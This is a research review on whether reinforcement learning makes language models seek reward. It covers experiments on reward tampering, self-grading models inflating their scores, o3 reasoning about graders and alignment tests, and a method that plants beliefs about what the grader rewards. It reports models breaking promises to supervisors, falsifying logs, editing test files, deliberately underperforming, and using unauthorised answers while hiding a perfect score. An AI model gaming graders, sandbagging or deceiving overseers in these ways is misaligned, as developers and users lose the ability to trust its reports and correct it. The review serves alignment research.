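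### Models that could change their own reward

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran the early experiment on tampering in 2024. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to do. By Turner's count, it altered its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

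Turner takes this as support, since the model nearly always left an obviously vulnerable reward function alone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) stresses that tampering appeared at all, and that neither retraining the model not to game its tasks nor training it to be harmless removed it. The review also notes that the sequence of tasks was artificial and may not arise naturally. Because that sequence was meant to encourage gaming, the low rate of tampering is reasonable evidence that this model had no strong drive to control its reward, but weak evidence about today's models, which are much better at navigating computer systems.

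In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) made tampering much easier. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one version, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality.

When Llama was rewarded according to its own grades on a summarising task, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. A copy trained on the outside measure of quality reached about 0.20 on that measure. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since Llama also graded its summaries too generously when the grades had no effect. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but still got about 75% of the answers right.

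These models got reward by controlling the measurement instead of doing the task. Yet a policy-gradient update would strengthen the habit of writing high grades whether or not the model understood what the grades were for. To test whether a trained model is pursuing reward, researchers could tell it that low grades now earn the reward. If it believed this and was pursuing reward, it would start writing low grades instead of continuing to write high ones out of habit.

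### Reasoning about graders during training

Larger models do refer to their graders. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They compared successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning on problem-solving, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. On ability tests, the share stayed at zero.

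The researchers also counted what they call metagaming, reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the situation described in the prompt. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because on one test metagaming climbed steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also became more likely to search its files for a grading program, so its actions changed as well as its written reasoning.

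Safety training had uneven effects. In a test where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers don't know whether the model improved on the log test because it had better motives or because it had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

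None of this shows that o3 was pursuing reward. Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour, and on some tests the rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it began. Researchers have to change a model's thoughts about the grader to find out whether those thoughts control what it does.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) defines reward-seeking as letting behaviour depend on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure it when pleasing the grader and helping the user call for the same behaviour.

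The researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if some claim were true. The documents described only what various parties prefer and never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because a model could have copied that behaviour.

A single new belief would be hard to interpret. If a model learns that its grader likes one style of code and starts to use it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

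grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B.

If the first copy uses style A in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always used the style users prefer would have a gap of −100 percentage points.

They used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which was included for comparison because models have little reason to follow it. To check the method, they applied it to three models, one trained to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader,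 which the researchers attributed to its weak training.

They then tested four checkpoints from o3's training on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average across these sets, the gap between the grader and every other party grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including realistic programming exercises.

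### Promises that depend on the grader

One test of honesty gives the model a coding task that it can finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the permissions it needs, the model must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. They then counted how often each copy made the promise and broke it.

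| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it more dishonest. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty hardly changed its behaviour, but learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped it breaking promises. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, made the promise and broke it. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

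Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their tests by editing the test files. In the version based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so this model had probably learned something broader than how to do that. The gap rose much less in a version of Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points. Redwood separately had the impression that Kimi had learned reward-seeking less strongly.

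### Whether the gap could have another cause

The late o3 checkpoint may just have remembered the documents better. All the checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents accurately, but later ones mentioned them more often while working. When the researchers kept only the attempts in which a model recalled the documents correctly, the average gap still grew. This check is weaker than it seems, because it left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on the ten sets of tasks the researchers had added to their original four.

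The models' written reasoning also mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's. This may simply be because the grader comes to mind more easily in a coding task. That explanation is largely compatible with reward-seeking and may describe how it works, since a model that thinks of the grader first and then does what the grader wants is close to what the researchers set out to measure.

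The researchers also tried an easier method, stating everyone's preferences in the prompt, but the gaps didn't grow between the early and late checkpoints. They argue that a capable model can recognise an open conflict between grader and user as a test and respond to the test instead of the conflict. However, they had expected reward-seeking to increase, and they preferred the method that found an increase. The checks on models with known preferences are a better reason to trust the document method, although the prompt method also passed a check of that kind. They also report adjusting the documents and training extensively before the results became reliable, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that the method had failed.

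The result is also limited in scope. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they aren't the model the public used, and they come from one training run of one model family. Most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does on particular kinds of input, which fits the common experience that a model can cheat on a scored coding task and still be useful in an open-ended discussion of software design.

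The experiment also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Both would earn the same training score, and both would change their behaviour when the grader's preferences changed.

### Whether the results meet Turner's criteria

Turner has published the conditions under which he would count his prediction as wrong. A published result must show a system that does all three things in the table. The last two columns show how these conditions apply to Africa and Ting's models and to the late o3 checkpoint.

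| Turner's condition | Self-grading models | Late o3 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Given a clear choice, takes reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in varied tasks | Doubtful, they gained reward without good work but never faced a clear choice | Partly, it followed the grader against the leadership, but in few kinds of task |
| Learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations | Yes, though in a set-up that let them write their own reward | Probably, since the documents taught beliefs and not behaviour |
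| Tries to influence the reward signal itself | Yes in effect, but perhaps only out of habit | Not tested |

Neither result meets all the conditions. The promise-breaking test comes closest to a choice between task and reward when the late checkpoint believes that the grader rewards honesty. It then nearly always gives up the trick that would finish the task, even though it believes the leadership wants it to use the trick. A decent assistant would also keep a promise, so the evidence is the 78-point difference, not the honest behaviour alone.

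Turner's demand for tampering is stricter than his own definition of a reward optimiser, which requires only that the agent choose reward over the task. A model that always put the grader's approval ahead of its users' interests, but never touched the reward code, would meet the definition without contradicting his prediction. Such a model would already be a serious problem for a developer. The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model in that direction. They also count against the broader impression left by the 2022 essay, that a trained model is unlikely to care about reward.

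Turner also predicts that even if a reward optimiser appears, researchers won't show that reinforcement learning alone produced it. They could show this by getting the same result from a model trained on text that never mentions AI. The rise during o3's training suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but o3 had already been trained on plenty of text about reward, so the rise doesn't show how much that text mattered.

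### Signs in newer models

Models released in 2026 also show evidence of reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. An earlier card describes a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious.

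The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. All these models acted to get a good result, or to avoid being caught with one they hadn't earned. None of these reports describes a model changing the reward signal itself. One of the researchers behind the July experiment said in a comment under *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* that awareness of how to exploit graders also increases over training in recent Anthropic models.

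The finding closest to Turner's original argument concerns Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that the model's internal activations differed between training tasks it could easily exploit and those it couldn't, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Fable 5 was therefore using that representation to score well. A policy-gradient update can strengthen a representation used in this way, as it strengthened the cleaning robot's response to an expected press of the button.
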